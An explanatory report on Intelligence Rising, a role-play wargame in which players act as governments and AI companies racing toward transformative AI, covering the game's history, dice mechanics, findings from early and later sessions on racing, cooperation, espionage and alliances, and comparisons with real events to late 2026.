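# Lessons from early runs of the AI strategy role-play game Intelligence Rising

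## What is Intelligence Rising, and how were its early versions played?

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the development of artificial intelligence. Players act as presidents, defence ministers and company executives in a world where AI grows steadily more powerful. A session lasts a few hours and covers about a decade, during which players bargain, invest, regulate and spy. A facilitator runs the session, decides the results of the players' actions and tells them how the world has changed.

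*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) was the first published description of the game. Shahar Avin, who trained in the history and philosophy of science, worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. Ross Gruetzemacher was at Auburn University's business college and wrote a doctoral dissertation on forecasting transformative AI. James Fox was in Oxford's engineering department. By the time they presented the paper in February 2020, the project had held more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each.

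They designed the game to train AI developers and policy professionals, by having them practise decisions they may one day face in real life, and to explore which technologies might arrive, who might deploy them, how they might affect society and how governments might respond. Exploration requires plausible events, but training can work even when the events are far-fetched, as long as players leave better prepared. The emphasis later shifted towards training. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, a study of 43 later sessions, describe the game as designed mainly for teaching, though still useful for exploration.

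Intelligence Rising's format comes from the wargame, an exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides in a conflict and an umpire or a set of rules determines the results. Wargames emerged in Prussia in the late eighteenth century as a safe way to teach strategy, and designers have since adapted them to diplomacy, nuclear escalation, cyber operations and business. Intelligence Rising keeps the rival sides, turns and umpire, but its players compete over research and influence rather than territory.

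Wargames range from discussions of a written prompt that take an hour or two to games that run for days with a separate panel of umpires. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place Intelligence Rising between these, as a tabletop exercise, which one person can usually run. That person also handles adjudication, which means deciding how a player's action turns out, by judgement, rules, dice or a mix of these.

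### From a three-person exercise to a designed game

In July 2017, Avin tried out an AI strategy role-play with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who were then at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that studied big-picture questions about humanity's prospects. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the Cambridge centre's page on the game, traces the idea to Avin's visit to FHI that year and a three-person role-play there "which did not end well". That year he also co-created a modification of the computer game Civilization V in which a player can win by building a superintelligent AI, but risks destroying everyone if the AI is unsafe.

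He also came to role-play through the academic literature. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a review first published in 2019, compared ways of thinking about AI's future, including novels, expert surveys, trend lines, workshops and video games. Novels have to entertain, and their authors aren't held accountable for misleading readers. Surveys show what experts believe but not why. Role-play would let experts and other people work through a future together, but Avin found hardly any realistic role-play games about AI. According to a note added to the later edition, that finding led directly to Intelligence Rising.

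For about two years, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher revised the free-form exercise at Cambridge. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report, Avin received $40,000 in March 2019 to scale up role-play for AI strategy research and training, including money to hire a research assistant. According to CSER, the project got its name only after it received a seed grant. This was probably the same grant, since the 2020 paper acknowledges no other funding.

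In September 2019 Avin led a five-day design workshop at FHI, with Gruetzemacher, Fox, Eran Dror and FHI's Anders Sandberg among the participants. The group covered a meeting room in post-it notes and produced the first version of the game with a fixed structure. The institute's closing report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), includes a photograph from the workshop.

This history explains why accounts of the game give different starting dates. The 2017 date refers to the exercise at FHI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention that exercise but date the game's initial development to 2018, and CSER counts its stages of development from 2018 too. Neither ties that year to a particular event, but it falls in the period when the exercise was becoming a continuing project. The Axios news story *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that academics have been developing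 the game since 2019, which matches the dates of the grant and the design workshop.

### The unstructured game

Most of the first 30 or so sessions used the earliest format, the unstructured game, which had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they could think of in the time available. The facilitator worked out the consequences from his own understanding of AI and politics.

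Where possible, the facilitator agreed the opening situation in advance with the players or the event's organiser; otherwise the group agreed it at the start of the session. In some games he met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to find out which strategic questions interested them and to develop their role. In others he announced the available roles and left the players to read up on them. The organisers varied the roles between sessions to see what stories emerged when players held different kinds of power. They tried heads of government, generals, diplomats, health officials, executives of technology, robotics and weapons firms, academics, campaigners, and bodies such as the EU and the UN.

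Each player then tried to steer the world towards their character's goals, within the limits that the real person or organisation would face. Avin and colleagues wanted players to be realistic but not overly conservative, and suggested as a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be one the player considers only 10% likely. This makes sense because if each of ten decisions has one option that is 90% likely, the chance that all ten go the likely way is only about 35%, so a game in which everybody always makes the obvious move is rather improbable.

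A game ran for four to eight turns, and each turn stood for one or two years, so that a session covered between 4 and 16 years. The starting date lay somewhere between 2020 and 2028. Within a turn the players went through these phases:

- They negotiated with one another, over shared data or a treaty, for instance.
- They took private actions, which they disclosed only to the facilitator, such as espionage or a secret research project.
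- They took public actions, such as regulating a product, taxing or breaking up a technology company, or launching an AI system in hospitals.
- The facilitator decided what had happened, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. He told individual teams what only they would know and gave everyone a "world update" at the start of the next turn.

Players could invent details to add to the facilitator's description of the world. According to CSER, games in this format typically continued until the arrival of radically transformative AI (RTAI), which is AI that changes society as much as farming or industry did.

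Avin and colleagues reproduce the closing update from one such game, held in Cambridge, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. The update is set in 2035. Unemployment stands at 17.1%, but most people are content, thanks to a universal basic income and other social services. Several sources have confirmed to the *New York Times* that someone has built artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's. The sources' confidence that the system is safe ranges from 25% to 75%. China is about to found a small city on Mars, and its first 10,000 citizens will arrive within the year.

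The update reads like a news bulletin and gives the players about as much information. They learn that the system exists, but get only a range of opinions on whether it is safe. The update also shows how much the format left to the facilitator. Three presidents made the policy decisions, while the facilitator determined both the pace of technology and the effects of the presidents' actions.

The debrief, a discussion held as soon as play ended, was partly a check on this. The facilitator revealed whatever had stayed hidden, and the players judged how well their characters had met their goals. They also discussed what had surprised them and recorded any disagreement with how he had resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues told every group that the game runs on a sped-up timeline, because they did not want players to take its pace as a forecast. They had compressed dramatic technological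 change into about a decade partly because nobody can convincingly play the politics of 2050 or 2100.

### The semi-structured game

Total freedom made sessions hard to compare and required a very knowledgeable facilitator. The semi-structured game, which came out of the 2019 workshop, had a fixed cast and written rules for AI research, but left diplomacy, regulation and most other actions as open as before. CSER reports that such changes made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people participate fully and reduced the expertise a facilitator needed.

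The designers also had particular questions in mind. They wanted to see how relations between the United States and China affect which technologies get built, how governments deal with companies that AI has made immensely rich, and why an organisation keeps its research secret or publishes it. The eight roles follow from these questions:

| Team | Roles |
|---|---|
| United States | President, secretary of defense |
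| China | President, minister of national defense |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | Chief executive, head of the AI lab |
| Tencent (Chinese technology company) | Chief executive, head of the AI lab |

Information sheets introduced the players to their organisations and characters. Unlike in the unstructured game, campaigners, academics and international bodies did not have their own players.

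Research in the new game followed a technology tree, a chart of AI advances. A team had to achieve the earlier technologies before it could attempt the later ones. Each technology made certain products and capabilities possible, and each product had a card listing the technology it required and its effect on the game's scores.

Each turn, a team divided its talent, a limited stock of AI research capacity, between research, which unlocked technologies on the tree, and development, which turned them into products and capabilities. It could run any project in public or in private. The facilitator then rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project to see whether the project succeeded. Players' other actions could move talent between organisations. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce because they expected competition for it to push players towards more inventive strategies.

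Another score, "world chaos", tracked global instability. It included side effects of AI that nobody in the game bore directly, such as the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change.

### One turn in numbers

The 2020 paper doesn't give the number a die must show for a project to succeed, so the following turn uses invented numbers. In this example, a project succeeds if at least one of its dice shows a six, so a project with *n* units of talent has a 1 − (5/6)ⁿ chance of success. A five or a six is a success in an undated set of player slides for a later version, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. The slides aren't evidence of the 2019 rule, but with their threshold the chance in this example would rise to 1 − (2/3)ⁿ.

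| Talent on the project | If only a six succeeds | If a five or six succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 31% | 56% |
| 3 | 42% | 70% |
| 4 | 52% | 80% |
| 5 | 60% | 87% |
| 6 | 67% | 91% |

In a hypothetical turn, Alphabet has six units of talent. During negotiations, the American president urges the company to build a medical product that voters will like, but Alphabet's head of AI would rather pursue the next technology on the tree. The two Alphabet players compromise by publicly assigning three units to the product and privately assigning three to the technology. Under the sixes-only rule, each project has a 42% chance of success. Both succeed 18% of the time, exactly one succeeds 49% of the time, and 33% of the time the company gets neither that year. The facilitator announces the product's result in the world update and tells Alphabet the technology's result in private. Tencent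 and the Chinese government may suspect a second project, but they have to decide how to respond without knowing whether it exists.

Had Alphabet put all six units on the technology, its chance of success there would have risen from 42% to 67%. Its chance of getting at least one advance would have stayed the same, because it would roll six dice either way. The split produces more successes on average, 0.84 per turn against 0.67, because each extra die on the same project adds less than the one before. The first die raises the chance of success by 17 percentage points and the sixth by only 7. A team that wants many advances should therefore spread its talent out, while concentrating it makes sense when one particular advance matters more than the rest.

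This is often the case on a technology tree, because a missed technology blocks everything that depends on it. For example, a team that wants two technologies in sequence within two turns gets both 44% of the time if it assigns six units of talent each turn, and 18% of the time if it assigns three. Doubling the talent makes success about two and a half times as likely, and the advantage grows with each further technology in the sequence.

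The same figures show why a team might spend its effort on recruitment. If Alphabet has six units on a technology and Tencent has three, their chances in a given turn are 67% and 42%. If Tencent lures one unit away from Alphabet, the chances become 60% and 52%, which cuts Alphabet's lead from 24 percentage points to 8. If a five or a six counts as success, the percentages are higher, but each extra die still adds less than the last, and talent still matters most on a long path.

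### What the later study adds

In this first tabletop version, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, all four teams committed to their actions without knowing what the others had chosen that turn, and the facilitator then resolved everything together. Besides dividing up its talent, each team could take two open-ended "policy actions" per turn, so a government that used both on a trade dispute had none left for AI safety. The teams also had a budget and scores for soft power (influence through persuasion and attraction), hard power (military force) and cyber power. The facilitator used these scores to resolve policy actions, and the results changed the scores.

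The 2020 paper does not mention the limit of two actions or the power scores, though it does say that product cards altered "game parameters", which is consistent with such scores. The study appeared more than five years after the workshop, when its authors had already revised the rules twice, so they may have attributed one or two later refinements to the first version. The 2020 online version was the first to have formal conditions for winning and losing.

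## What did the first thirty games teach the people who ran them?

Avin and colleagues drew their lessons from just over 30 events of 3 to 70 people, nearly all of them unstructured games. CSER reported in its *Six Month Report* (2019), which covers the winter of 2018–19, that Avin had run "over a dozen" exercises. By the next report, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, which lists events up to late September 2019, the count had passed thirty. The design workshop for the semi-structured game was held that September, so probably only a handful of sessions used the new rules. Avin and colleagues call the number small but give no figure.

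The players varied widely in what they knew about AI and geopolitics, and a few worked at leading AI labs. In March 2019 Avin also ran a simulation at the Augmented Intelligence Summit, a meeting of policy, research and business leaders.

Avin and colleagues' "preliminary results" are the impressions of people who watched many sessions closely, but also designed the game and decided what happened in it. The paper doesn't include the number of games that ended in a treaty, an accident or a safe system, and it includes no test of what players learned.

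### Many topics, few patterns

The unstructured games produced a list of 21 topics, and a single game often touched on five or more. Some are standard concerns of AI policy, such as international agreements, autonomous weapons, surveillance and the supply of computer hardware. Others are less expected, such as religion, social robots and new social movements.

The list includes every topic that came up at least once. Espionage might have featured in twenty-five games and religion in one, and each would still get one line. The list is therefore evidence of the range of ideas players had, but not of what usually happens in a game.

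Avin and colleagues argue that role-play is useful partly because it produces improbable events that ordinary forecasting misses. They cite H. A. DeWeerd, who found in 1974 that readers tend to reject predictions that differ from their own, yet accept equally strange events once they have happened. A player who has spent an afternoon dealing with a strange event in a game may find it harder to dismiss.

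Patterns were hard to find because so much changed from one game to the next. If three presidents sign a treaty in one game, but a general, a weapons manufacturer and a campaigner fail to agree on one in another, the difference could come from the roles, the players' temperaments, the opening situation or the facilitator's rulings. The organisers varied most of these at once. Group size also varied, and one facilitator can follow the 3 possible pairs of negotiators among three players but not the 2,415 among seventy.

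The players' interests also shaped the list. The facilitator tailored some roles to those interests in advance, so a topic could come up only because somebody had requested it.

The semi-structured game kept the cast and the research rules fixed, which made regularities easier to spot. The designers reported six, three of which mainly concern how to run such a game.

### Lessons about running a game

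Avin and colleagues report that players knew some of the eight roles far better than others. Many had at least some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but fewer understood technology executives or the heads of AI labs. They add that a good facilitator can explain the basics of a role during play, but everyone gets more out of the game when the players already know something about AI and the settings in which people make decisions about it.

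This is awkward for a training game, since the people with the most to learn are the least prepared to play. Briefing players helps, but meeting eight of them individually, as the facilitator did before some unstructured games, would take two to four hours, about as long as a session. The semi-structured game used information sheets instead, which took less time.

Observers also learn less from the game when players do not know their roles well. Half of the eight roles are corporate, and if the person playing Alphabet's chief executive has little idea of what a chief executive can do, the company's behaviour in that session is largely guesswork. Observers can learn little from it about how a real company would behave.

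A second difficulty was that each advance in AI opened up further technologies and products, and the growing number of options could overwhelm players. Some chose at random, some quickly picked a target that seemed "good enough", and others fixed on one distant technology and worked towards it.

A team's choices multiply quickly as the number of projects grows. A team with six units of talent can divide them among three projects in 28 ways, among six in 462 and among ten in 5,005. It must then decide which projects to keep secret, while the other teams wait to negotiate.

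Avin and colleagues concede that the game's mechanics partly cause this, but they think it "may capture a real issue". They expect it to matter most if AI speeds up AI research and progress stays hard to predict. Real decision-makers would then also face a list of options that grows faster than they can assess it. The suggestion is reasonable, although a government or large company has staff to sort through its options, while a player has a few minutes and perhaps one teammate.

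Not all three responses indicate confusion, either. Aiming for one distant technology can be a good strategy on a technology tree, where concentrating talent helps. A facilitator can't tell just from seeing a team pursue a single goal whether the players have a plan or have given up on comparing the alternatives. The debrief is a good time to ask them.

The lesson for facilitators is to offer fewer choices or introduce them more slowly. According to CSER, later revisions simplified technology development.

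Some players added their own options, proposing products that had no card and founding new organisations in the middle of the game. Avin and colleagues mention this briefly, without explaining it or saying how often it happened. It fits their hope that scarce talent would push players towards inventive strategies, but it also brings back some of the problems of the unstructured game. When a player invents a product, the facilitator has to decide which technology it requires, how hard it is to build and how it changes the game's scores. Two facilitators could easily decide differently, which would make their sessions less comparable.

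Avin and colleagues consider the debrief crucial because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge, and because it helps players absorb what they have learned. Exposing those biases and gaps is especially important when the facilitator has had to improvise. The benefit to players seems plausible, but the researchers did not compare sessions with and without a debrief.

### Lessons about AI strategy

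The other three observations concern what players did with power, and the most detailed is about cooperation. Avin and colleagues write that agreements to work together on AI safety, and to restrict some of the uses of AI that destabilise the world, seem to be robustly beneficial and are "often necessary" for all players to achieve a good outcome.

They name three circumstances in which players reached such agreements more easily:

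- The players were inclined to cooperate from the start.
- Cooperation began early in the game, and the players then maintained and extended it.
- The players recognised a common threat, because someone was close to completing an unsafe technology or because a major accident had just happened.

Teams that had spied on one another, sabotaged projects, poached staff or imposed tariffs could sometimes repair relations once they faced a common threat and saw that they needed to cooperate.

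The first two circumstances are hard to separate. Players who like to cooperate tend to do so early, so an early agreement may be a sign of cooperative players rather than a cause of later success. A facilitator could test this by randomly assigning players to games that begin with or without an agreement in place and comparing the results.

The distinction matters for policy because a government can start negotiations earlier but can't choose its rivals' temperament. Waiting for a common threat is a poor alternative, because the threat may come as an accident, and by then the dangerous technology may be finished or nearly finished.

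The game also had no formal conditions for winning in 2019, so the players and the facilitator had to judge how good each outcome was. The facilitator had decided what the players' agreements achieved. The finding that cooperation was often necessary therefore depends partly on his view of how dangerous AI would be without it.

Avin and colleagues' firmest observation is that in "almost all games", players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare for research. They did this even when they couldn't tell what the next advance would be worth, or when earlier advances had already proved risky or destabilising. Avin and colleagues don't explain why. Two obvious possible reasons are fear of a rival's progress and the design of the game, in which research is one of the main things to do.

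"Almost all" would be more informative with a number. A pattern that occurs in only 55% of all the games people might play has a 5% chance of appearing in five games out of five, and one that occurs in 74% has the same chance of appearing in ten out of ten. This calculation assumes the games are independent, but the real ones shared designers and rules, so even a pattern seen in every game would have been weaker evidence than these figures imply.

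The findings on cooperation and the race are compatible. Avin and colleagues describe agreements on safety and some uses of AI, but mention none that limited research. Players could therefore promise to share safety techniques or to keep AI out of certain weapons while still spending everything they could on the next technology. Whether such promises are enough depends on whether the danger comes mainly from how people use a system or from the system's existence.

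The last observation concerns alliances. Players formed several kinds, and Avin and colleagues report that these "can prove stable":

- a government with a company from its own country
- one government with another
- one organisation with another
- individual players across organisations, such as the heads of the two AI labs

The link between the heads of the labs is the most unusual of these because it connects an American company to a Chinese one below the level of their chief executives. It suggests that the sides players take don't always match the game's official teams.

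This is the weakest evidence of the three, though. It shows that each type of alliance held at least once, but not how often it failed. "Stable" also means only that an alliance lasted for the rest of a session, which is a few hours of play, however many years those hours represent. The alliances could also affect the race differently. A government that backs its national champion may intensify it, while an alliance between Washington and Beijing could slow it. The early games showed that players could sustain either alliance, but not which one to expect.

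The designers had built the semi-structured game around seven questions, and these observations leave most of them open. They had asked, for instance, how far governments will pay for the harm their leading companies cause, how companies weigh risky basic research against profitable products, and how decisions about present-day AI change the choices available later. This is understandable after so few games under the new rules, and Avin and colleagues say only that "a few patterns are beginning to emerge".

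### What the players thought

Player satisfaction with the unstructured games "appears high", according to Avin and colleagues. Most players said they would like to play again, and many wanted to read more about the organisations, roles, actions or strategic questions they had encountered. Feedback on both formats suggested that the games conveyed their central themes, including competition between powerful actors and the experience of making momentous decisions under time pressure. Avin and colleagues believe this led players to engage more with these questions.

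An interest in further reading is a good sign for a teaching tool, but none of this measures learning. A player can enjoy the game and still come away with a false idea of how governments work. The organisers would have to test players' knowledge or judgement before and after a session to show that the game teaches something, ideally comparing them with a similar group that spent the time on a lecture or reading. They would need to follow players for much longer to show that it prepares people for real decisions.

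Selection bias may also play a part. The project invited interested readers to sign up through an online form, and people who volunteer for a game about AI are more likely than most to enjoy it. CSER reports that the organisers later added surveys before and after play, observation during the game, and the facilitator's assessment.

### Powerful roles and fast progress

One of the two limitations Avin and colleagues stress is that they concentrated on powerful actors, especially in the semi-structured game, where nobody played a worker who had lost a job to AI or a citizen under surveillance. In the Cambridge game with three presidents, the unemployed appeared only as a percentage in the facilitator's closing update.

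Avin and colleagues mention two possible extensions, both based on other role-play games. One puts players in the position of marginalised people, which has sometimes been very successful at building empathy. The other takes a more detached view to show forces that no single actor controls. Either could change the strategic lessons as well as the moral ones, because a president who faces a player speaking for angry voters may find it harder to put every spare resource into research.

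The other limitation is the sped-up timeline. They acknowledge that such rapid progress is "in no way certain" and that experts disagree widely about when AI might transform society. They give three reasons for assuming it anyway:

- Role-play is at its best with large and uncertain changes. Forecasters can predict small ones by extrapolating from past or present examples.
- A fast timeline makes the game more dramatic and engaging.
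- If AI does transform society within decades, it becomes extremely important to prepare the people who will have to make the decisions.

The first two reasons concern what makes a good game, and the third is conditional, like the case for holding a fire drill without expecting a fire. None of them is an argument that progress will be fast, so the assumption does little harm in training as long as players understand it.

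The fast timeline is a bigger drawback when the game is used to explore the future, because a game in which AI nearly always advances quickly can't show how governments and companies would behave if progress stalled, or if they had thirty years to negotiate instead of ten. The designers recognised that the fast timeline would put some people off. They were already working on versions with less dramatic changes that would look more closely at the short- and medium-term effects of technologies where researchers were making real progress.

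## Did later games and real events bear out the early lessons?

Players in the later games raced towards more powerful AI, as they had in the early ones. Cooperation was harder than it had looked in 2020, and alliances were less varied. Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Every game used Intelligence Rising Online, which the team built for remote play during the pandemic and later also used in person.

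### Who played, and what the facilitators wrote down

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

All five conferences were part of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and are often worried about AI. The games at these conferences had 20 to 60 players each, while the others had 4 to 20, and usually 8 to 12.

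The article's text describes the conference games as unpaid and divides the other 38 into 22 paid and 17 unpaid, which adds up to 39. Its appendix, which lists every game, shows that one conference game, held in the United States in March 2023, was paid. This accounts for the discrepancy, so the other 38 were 21 paid and 17 unpaid games.

Most groups knew more about AI than the general public does. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 others more than half were training to do so. Another 14 had at least a couple of such players.

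Avin facilitated 20 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, and at least two of them worked together in ten games. The team encouraged facilitators to complete a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking the prominence of eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states. They did this for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitator also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. At least 15 or so games had neither document, so the facilitators had to rely on memory.

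Alexander Saeri, the only one of the four authors who had not facilitated a game, led the next steps. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each of them then separately listed what policymakers should know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. The three facilitators put their answers on virtual post-it notes and worked together to sort them into named groups. Twelve of these groups cover recurring storylines and behaviours.

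This procedure was more systematic than the one behind the 2020 observations, but the article still reports how often most of its findings occurred in phrases like "most games" or "quite a few games". It does not include the theme rankings, which could have given rough frequencies for 17 games.

### What changed in the rules

Teams could now formally win or lose. According to the player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins if it keeps its hard, soft or cyber power or its budget three points above the next highest for a full turn. It also wins if it safely develops RTAI. In the game, RTAI is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this version means a system that pursues goals on its own, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of specialised systems that together are as capable as an AGI. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or anyone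 develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures.

A government with seven points of cyber power therefore wins if its closest rival has four and can't narrow the gap within a turn. This gives governments a reason to build up their cyber forces from the start, even if they don't want to build RTAI.

The designers also simplified the technology tree to two lanes, which left players with far fewer options to compare than in 2019. One lane covers language and models of how the world works, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. RTAI is at the fourth and highest level. At the first level of the language lane, a team that develops a general language model gains a unit of talent. The team can then develop a text-completion product that raises its budget, or automated propaganda that raises its soft power.

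AI products now also created "concerns", harmful side effects such as misinformation that players could try to reduce. The designers intended companies to race ahead and leave governments to deal with the consequences, unless governments regulated or planned early. In most games, governments failed to keep up. Global stability started at 7 out of 10 and often fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

The three facilitators still differed slightly in how they resolved some open-ended actions, such as a government's attempt to nationalise a company.

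### Players kept racing

Later games repeated the race that Avin and colleagues had seen in almost all the early ones. When research was public, companies almost always ended up racing one another. They poached one another's talent and favoured projects that would attract more. As they approached RTAI, they either ignored safety until the very end or tried to persuade governments to share the cost.

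Governments usually joined the race by backing companies with money, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority of games they competed directly, which often required them to take control of a company first.

In almost all games, the facilitators explicitly offered a team that was about to deploy RTAI the option of waiting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about AI safety from their own backgrounds and had spoken about its importance during the game.

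Some players paused before anyone reached AGI or CAIS. The facilitators write that this frequently led to better outcomes, although they add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. They don't report how many games included a pause. It seems players could sometimes agree to stop research, but a team ready to deploy a system went ahead.

More than one team often reached RTAI on the final turn. Each team then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and a single unsafe system led to a bad ending. If each system had a hypothetical 80% chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 64% of the time, and three would all be safe 51% of the time.

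### Cooperation mattered, but late agreements failed

The facilitators still found that good outcomes almost always required coordination. Players had the best chance when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several game years and eventually signed a treaty with strict verification. This supports the observation from the first games that cooperation is easier when players start early and maintain it.

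The later games offer less support for another early observation, that a common threat makes agreement easier. RTAI nearing completion is such a threat, and it did lead players to negotiate, but they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both the United States and China. When players did sign a hasty agreement, one side often broke it, and the game ended in cyber or military conflict.

In the few games where players agreed to slow RTAI or develop it jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if players had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

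A treaty with several members is fragile even when each member is fairly reliable. If four teams each had an independent 90% chance of complying, all four would comply only 66% of the time. At 80% each, the figure falls to 41%. In the game, a team might also cheat because it expects others to, which would make full compliance even less likely.

Even when everybody respected a treaty, the facilitator typically still rolled dice to decide whether the finished system was safe. In some games, governments acted firmly on AI safety in the early turns but then lost interest and moved on to other goals.

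Under the new rules, the United States held an election every two turns. The facilitators found that agreements were especially likely to collapse when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, though the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president.

### Alliances followed national lines

In later games, players mostly formed an American and a Chinese bloc, whereas alliances in the early games had varied. The players representing China and its technology company often sat at the same table and planned their turns together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The American government team, by contrast, often spent the early turns trying to win over American companies.

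American companies also went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones did. Late in the game, China often nationalised its company, while the United States usually settled for a public-private partnership in which the company kept the final say over deploying RTAI. The facilitators think this made coordination easier for China.

The format may explain part of this change. Each player had an individual role in the 2019 game, but in the later version, according to its slides, players are assigned to teams. This leaves less room for alliances like the early one between the heads of rival AI labs. The evidence from China's side is also limited, since most players came from Europe and the United States.

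Over the four years, the facilitators saw players arrive with more knowledge of AI risk and play their roles more confidently. As a result, games focused more on the difficult parts of races and coordination.

Many players felt much more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones, but the facilitators could not tell whether they played the Western ones more accurately. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

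### Theft, and attacks by the side that was losing

Espionage often decided the later games. The facilitators describe the theft of secret research methods or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) as one of the most common events in all games. A team could lead for hours and then discover on the last turn that a rival had copied its work.

This was partly because one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The bloc that was behind in research had a reason to steal and the means to do it. Teams sometimes pooled their cyber power for defence, but an attack could still succeed with a lucky dice roll. Players also used older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees.

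Stolen research could restart a race that had seemed over. A team that couldn't catch up could attack instead. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place tried to stop the leader from completing RTAI, usually through a cyber operation or military force. A few games included the use of nuclear weapons.

The facilitators attribute this to the losing side's fear. If RTAI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a rival government may believe that its survival is at stake and that an attack is justified. Making the system safe does not remove this motive, because a safe system that serves one side's values may still threaten the other. The facilitators therefore came to believe that guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical to a good outcome. They concede that this guarantee would be very hard to enforce once one side had RTAI.

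Military conflict never improved the final stage of a game. It destroyed data centres, talent and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to rush. Building up armed forces was sometimes less destabilising than building up cyber power, possibly because cyber forces are easier to build in secret.

In about a third of the most recent games, China seized the chip factories in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, because it wanted computing power. This slowed American companies considerably but did not stop AI progress.

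### A treaty that failed in ten minutes

These patterns combined in one game, almost certainly played on 27 February 2021. The facilitator and players published their recollections on 5 March and wrote that they had played the previous Saturday. They described the online version, which had formal ways to win. The appendix to the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues lists a remote game that Gruetzemacher ran on 27 February for a training course, so the game the players described was very probably one of the 43.

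The Americans spent six game years negotiating the Singapore Agreement, which players named after the voice channel they had used. Under it, the United States would stop Alphabet from advancing AI capabilities, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research. It was the kind of early, ambitious agreement favoured in the 2020 observations.

The agreement had no arbiter, and companies outside the game's four teams, such as OpenAI, had not signed it. The facilitator, who controlled those companies, told the players that their research was continuing. The Chinese side had also been secretly building cyber power from the first turn. When its player retyped a draft of the agreement, a promise not to hack disappeared, and the Americans signed under time pressure without noticing.

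Later, China came close to winning through cyber power alone. The Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons, but Alphabet instead worked on human-level decision-making, which opened the way to AGI. The player wanted to keep this secret but did not understand the rules for secret actions, so everyone found out.

China responded with a cyberattack and a conventional attack on Alphabet's headquarters. This left Alphabet with one unit of talent for its attempt at AGI, and the roll failed. The United States then launched nuclear weapons at Chinese technology companies and cyber forces, but this did not stop China from gaining a decisive advantage. China chose CAIS, spent years checking its safety and deployed it successfully. It then used the system to establish a communist world government.

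One American player recalled that the agreement fell apart within about ten minutes, including two minutes in which the player could have acted against Alphabet but was too shocked to think of it. The player also pointed out that under the rules, either one team won or everybody lost. The wish to cooperate had come from the players themselves.

The ending also complicates the finding that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, because China took years to check its system before fully deploying it. The facilitators may not have counted this as a delay, since China planned the checks in advance and had no serious rival left. If so, the game suggests that teams can be careful only after they have won a race.

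### Comparison with events up to December 2026

Real events can illustrate the game's storylines but not test them, because there is only one real history and, with twelve groups of storylines to choose from, it's easy to find one that resembles the news.

The game's designers set its pace of AI progress faster than their own median estimates, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that by 2024 it had turned out to be surprisingly close to reality. This is a general impression, as they don't match levels of the game's technology tree to real systems and dates. The designers had not anticipated ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, after 27 of the 43 games, but they had included a surge in the popularity of AI products.

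The game's designers were less successful at predicting which resources would matter. They had focused on talent partly because, in 2019, so many leading researchers worked at one lab, DeepMind. By 2024 they considered computing power a dominant factor in which actors held power at the frontier of AI. The game's talent score came to represent researchers, data and computing power together, and the designers also created a separate mechanism for computing power at a player's request.

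The game also underrated start-ups. Players ran giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks. The designers had included Microsoft mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. They later acknowledged that small companies were producing the most innovative AI and the best products. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers, although both relied on larger firms for money and computing power. A game in which Alphabet and Tencent are the only companies with players can't show how a start-up's founders would behave, or how they would bargain with the investors they depend on.

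One of the closest parallels concerns autonomous weapons. In many games, the American government asked technology companies to develop them. Some companies refused, but in quite a few games companies agreed in exchange for resources, and sometimes did the work in secret.

In the real world, Anthropic asked the government to promise not to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026).

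Similar conflicts arose in the game, where players usually settled them with a bargain. The facilitators thought that companies' wealth and influence protected them from drastic government measures. Anthropic instead held out, and the government penalised it despite its wealth.

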